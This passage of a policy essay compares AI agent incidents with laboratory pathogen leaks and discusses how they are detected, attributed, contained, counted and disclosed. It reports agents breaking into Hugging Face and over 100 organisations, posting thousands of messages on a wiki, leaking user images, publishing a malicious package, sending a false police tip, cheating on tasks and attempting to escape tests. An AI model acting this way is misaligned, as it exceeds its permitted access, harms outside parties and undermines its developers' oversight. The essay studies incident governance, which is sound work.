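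She is largely right about reporting. An American university must immediately tell the Select Agent Program if a technician is exposed to anthrax, whereas California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report a break-in at another company. But she overstates the contrast. By October, AI developers had some legal duties in California and the EU, and the American rules for virology have gaps, especially for privately funded research.

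In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) also points to gaps in the federal rules for risky research and discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic stepped in voluntarily, not because regulation required it. Regulation did not make Texas A&M report its *Brucella* infection either.

The satire treats an AI agent on someone else's computer as a virus in a new host. The comparison fairly describes an organisation harmed by somebody else's experiment, but people find, trace and stop agents and viruses in different ways.

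### Detection

An infection from a laboratory can be discovered even if the laboratory doesn't report it, because sick people go to doctors. Janet Parker, the Singapore student and the Beijing nurse all reached a hospital that eventually identified the disease. An AI incident may not make anyone sick, so outsiders may not have a similar way to discover it.

In mid-May 2026 OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had so few users that hardly anyone was there to complain, and the researchers could reconstruct events only because the wiki had kept its edit history,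 from which they rebuilt deleted pages.

Inside a company, automated monitors have to detect incidents, as doctors did for laboratory infections. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered services already in use, so it doesn't measure the share of escapes from tests that monitors miss. It does suggest that a company relying on automated alerts alone will miss many incidents. Too many alerts are also a problem, because staff have to check them. OpenAI's staff received a relevant alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

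Developers that keep transcripts have a major advantage over laboratories, because they can search for incidents that nobody reported at the time. A laboratory has no record of a technician breathing in an invisible mist, and it cannot search its files for needle injuries that nobody wrote down. Anthropic found its January incident by going back through its transcripts, seven months after it happened. Not knowing about an incident is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer that had the transcripts and never searched them than it is for a laboratory.

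The case for disclosure is stronger because outsiders detect incidents poorly, but a duty to report would achieve little if developers could delete the evidence or leave it unread. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators may need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The nearest equivalent for laboratories is a requirement to test staff regularly for infection.

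### Attribution

Parker's virus was indistinguishable from a strain that Bedson's staff had been using, and the comparison did not depend on anyone's honesty about the accident. An AI agent's actions have no genome to compare, so linking them to a developer depends mostly on ordinary computer evidence, such as network addresses, server names, login details and timestamps. Klonick recounts that Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated. That sophistication could not show which developer was responsible, and the name of an OpenAI server was far more useful for identifying it.

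Once a developer has the victim's records, it can compare them step by step with its own transcripts. Only the developer has those transcripts, but the comparison may be more conclusive than a strain match, since it can show who did what and when. In Birmingham, investigators had a strain match but still disagreed about whether the virus had spread through an air duct.

Even proof of which model carried out an attack would not always show who was responsible. Anyone with an account can run a released model, so a break-in by GPT-5.6 Sol could be the work of OpenAI, a customer or a criminal. The 1977 influenza was hard to trace for the same reason, because several countries might have had the old virus in a freezer. An unreleased model is more like the foot-and-mouth strain at Pirbright, which had very few possible sources, but outsiders have no sample of the model to compare with what they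 find.

Besides Hugging Face, the agents in that episode also got into the environment of a Modal Labs customer and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. It is unclear how many of them had noticed the activity or could have found out whose agents were responsible.

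A hospital can sometimes trace an infection without the laboratory's help, but victims of an AI agent will often need the developer to tell them what happened. Direct notification is therefore more important for AI than for pathogens. Developers also have a stronger temptation to stay silent, because they are less likely to be found out.

### Containment

The Beijing student's infection spread to seven other people without any further mistake at the institute. Developers, by contrast, can usually stop their own models. Britain's AISI shut down its tests within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving its system. In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. It told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards and improvements in place.

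This difference weakens one argument for disclosure. Health authorities announce a SARS case partly so that people who may have been exposed can isolate themselves before they infect others. Once a developer has stopped a model and closed the route it used, most of the public has nothing urgent to do. People may well want to know what happened so that they can judge the company, but that can usually wait a few days.

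The people directly affected need to be told promptly, because stopping a model does not undo what it has done. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and shutting down the agents would not delete copies that strangers had already saved. During Anthropic's tests, a Claude model published a malicious package that fifteen real systems installed. The owners of those systems needed to know, just as a SARS patient's contacts need to know that they were exposed.

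A developer can also stop only the copies of a model that it controls. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, other people can run and alter the model. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes this problem with models for biological research. Some developers chose not to train their models on data about viruses, but if the data is still online, other people can take the models and train them on it. A dangerous fault in a widely copied model would be much more like an infectious disease. The developer would not know whom to contact, so a prompt public warning would matter more than it does for a model on the developer's own servers.

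### Volume

Canada's laboratories confirmed 71 exposure incidents in 2024. Mills reported that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow well beyond that. Most were not known to have caused any harm. Cross puts the cost of OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data at $500,000 a day.

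These numbers are not comparable, because some of the AI events happened in tests designed to make models misbehave. When a virologist deliberately infects a mouse in a sealed cabinet, the infection is an experimental result rather than an accident. The same is true when a developer tests whether a model will try to leave its test environment, and the model tries and fails. If all the AI events were treated like laboratory accidents, no regulator could read all the reports.

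Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of the runs of one such test, where escaping was the only way to complete its task. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. A regulator would learn more from the rate, which Anthropic published, than from 3,000 separate incident forms.

The count also depends on what one calls an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700. Canada deals with a milder version of this problem by counting incidents and people separately.

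The number of actions is therefore a good reason not to report every minor one separately, but a poor reason to leave out those that reach outsiders. Even the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI alerted are fewer than the 273 release reports that the Select Agent Program received in 2024. Totals would usually be enough for attempts that never left the test environment.

Someone still has to separate the serious events from the trivial ones. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki episode because it considered it similar to others it had already shared, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outsiders disagreed as soon as they saw the posts. A laboratory director makes the same kind of judgement when deciding that a spill was harmless, but a developer may make it thousands of times, so a mistaken rule could hide far more incidents.

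### Motive

The institutions that concealed laboratory accidents were mostly protecting reputations, research programmes or the standing of a state, whereas AI companies have customers and investors to worry about. After the Hugging Face break-in, Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security firm, asked why any enterprise would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. The Stack quotes a talk, published days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, in which the speaker warned that once a company loses trust, it is very hard to regain. Klonick describes OpenAI's initial public offering as imminent, so the company also had prospective investors to consider.

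An AI company can also gain from disclosing an incident. Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI's announcement doubled as an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they had broken into a real company by accident. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that helps sell an industry's products by accepting its grandest claims. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in. A virology institute probably could not attract funders by announcing that its virus was unusually good at escaping.

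Some evidence goes against her reading. According to the blog post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI on another occasion took a misbehaving internal model offline and wrote a candid report about it, but kept the report off its official account because it feared people would see it as self-promotion. Commercial rivalry can also bring incidents to light, as when Anthropic searched its own transcripts after OpenAI's announcement.

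Disclosure is still necessary, but a company may choose which incidents to publish, and how to describe them, with customers in mind. A free-form announcement is therefore a poor substitute for answers to fixed questions, such as which safeguards the staff had switched off, or who first saw the warning and when. Those answers are harder to use to promote a product.

Small penalties are also less effective when so much money is involved. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI was reportedly spending every two days on its review. A developer concerned only with cost could save far more than the fine by not doing such a review. For military and other state developers, which may have no share price, the older motives of secrecy and national prestige still apply, and the laboratory precedent needs the least adjustment.

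### Were these just ordinary security failures?

Several security specialists think the talk of escapes misses the point. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, a security company, called the Hugging Face break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system had not gone rogue but had cheated at a task OpenAI gave it. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had not isolated the test particularly well or monitored it closely. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI questioned in The Stack why the agents had access to a caching proxy, a go-between that stores copies of files, which he considered entirely unnecessary.

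Klonick argues that the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners", and that laws aimed at all-powerful machines, such as a requirement for a kill switch, would not fix a badly configured test.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, partly disagrees. He told Scientific American that the agents were "rogue" in the sense that they went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if they had no malicious goals of their own. OpenAI's account gives him some support. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models concluded that some of their tasks might be impossible, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. They looked for the answers on another company's servers, which badly configured software does not normally do.

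But the disagreement matters less for disclosure than it seems to. Most laboratory accidents were also ordinary failures, and people could want them reported without believing that the virus had any intent. In one case, a scientist cleaned up a leaking bag in a hurry. In another, researchers in Beijing never checked whether their virus was dead.

If these were ordinary security failures, the obvious model would be data-breach notification, which every American state already requires. Companies know how to do it, and the people whose information has leaked get a warning they can act on. It would fit some AI incidents well, perhaps including the leaked ChatGPT images, depending on what they showed. OpenAI says it followed "a traditional security incident response playbook" after the Hugging Face break-in, and it did tell the victim and the public quickly once it had traced the attack.

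The problem with such a rule is that it puts the duty to report on the victim, because the source of an ordinary breach is a criminal who can't be expected to report it. After the July break-in, the rule could have required Hugging Face to notify its users without requiring OpenAI to explain to anyone how its agents had got out. Klonick instead proposes mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

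A breach-reporting rule would also not cover Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police or the messages on the German wiki, because neither involved stealing data.

OpenAI ran into this gap. In the statement that Engadget printed, it said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developer did not intend) largely as a research question, to write up in research publications. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security matter, so it became public within a day of being traced. The wiki incident stayed private until outsiders found it, because OpenAI treated it as research. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published eleven days after the statement, was an attempt to bring incidents like the wiki one into the open.

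Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, prefers to compare the incidents with industrial accidents. In *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026), he emphasizes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the risks of the test. Customers suffer when a cloud service fails, but they chose the service and accepted its terms, whereas Hugging Face was "downwind", like a town beside a chemical plant.

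The same was true of Janet Parker, who worked upstairs from a smallpox laboratory, and of the farmers near Pirbright. In Sverdlovsk it was literally true. A breach notice would tell such people what they had lost, but they would also need to know what had got out, how, and whether it could happen again. The operator's records are the first place to look for those answers.
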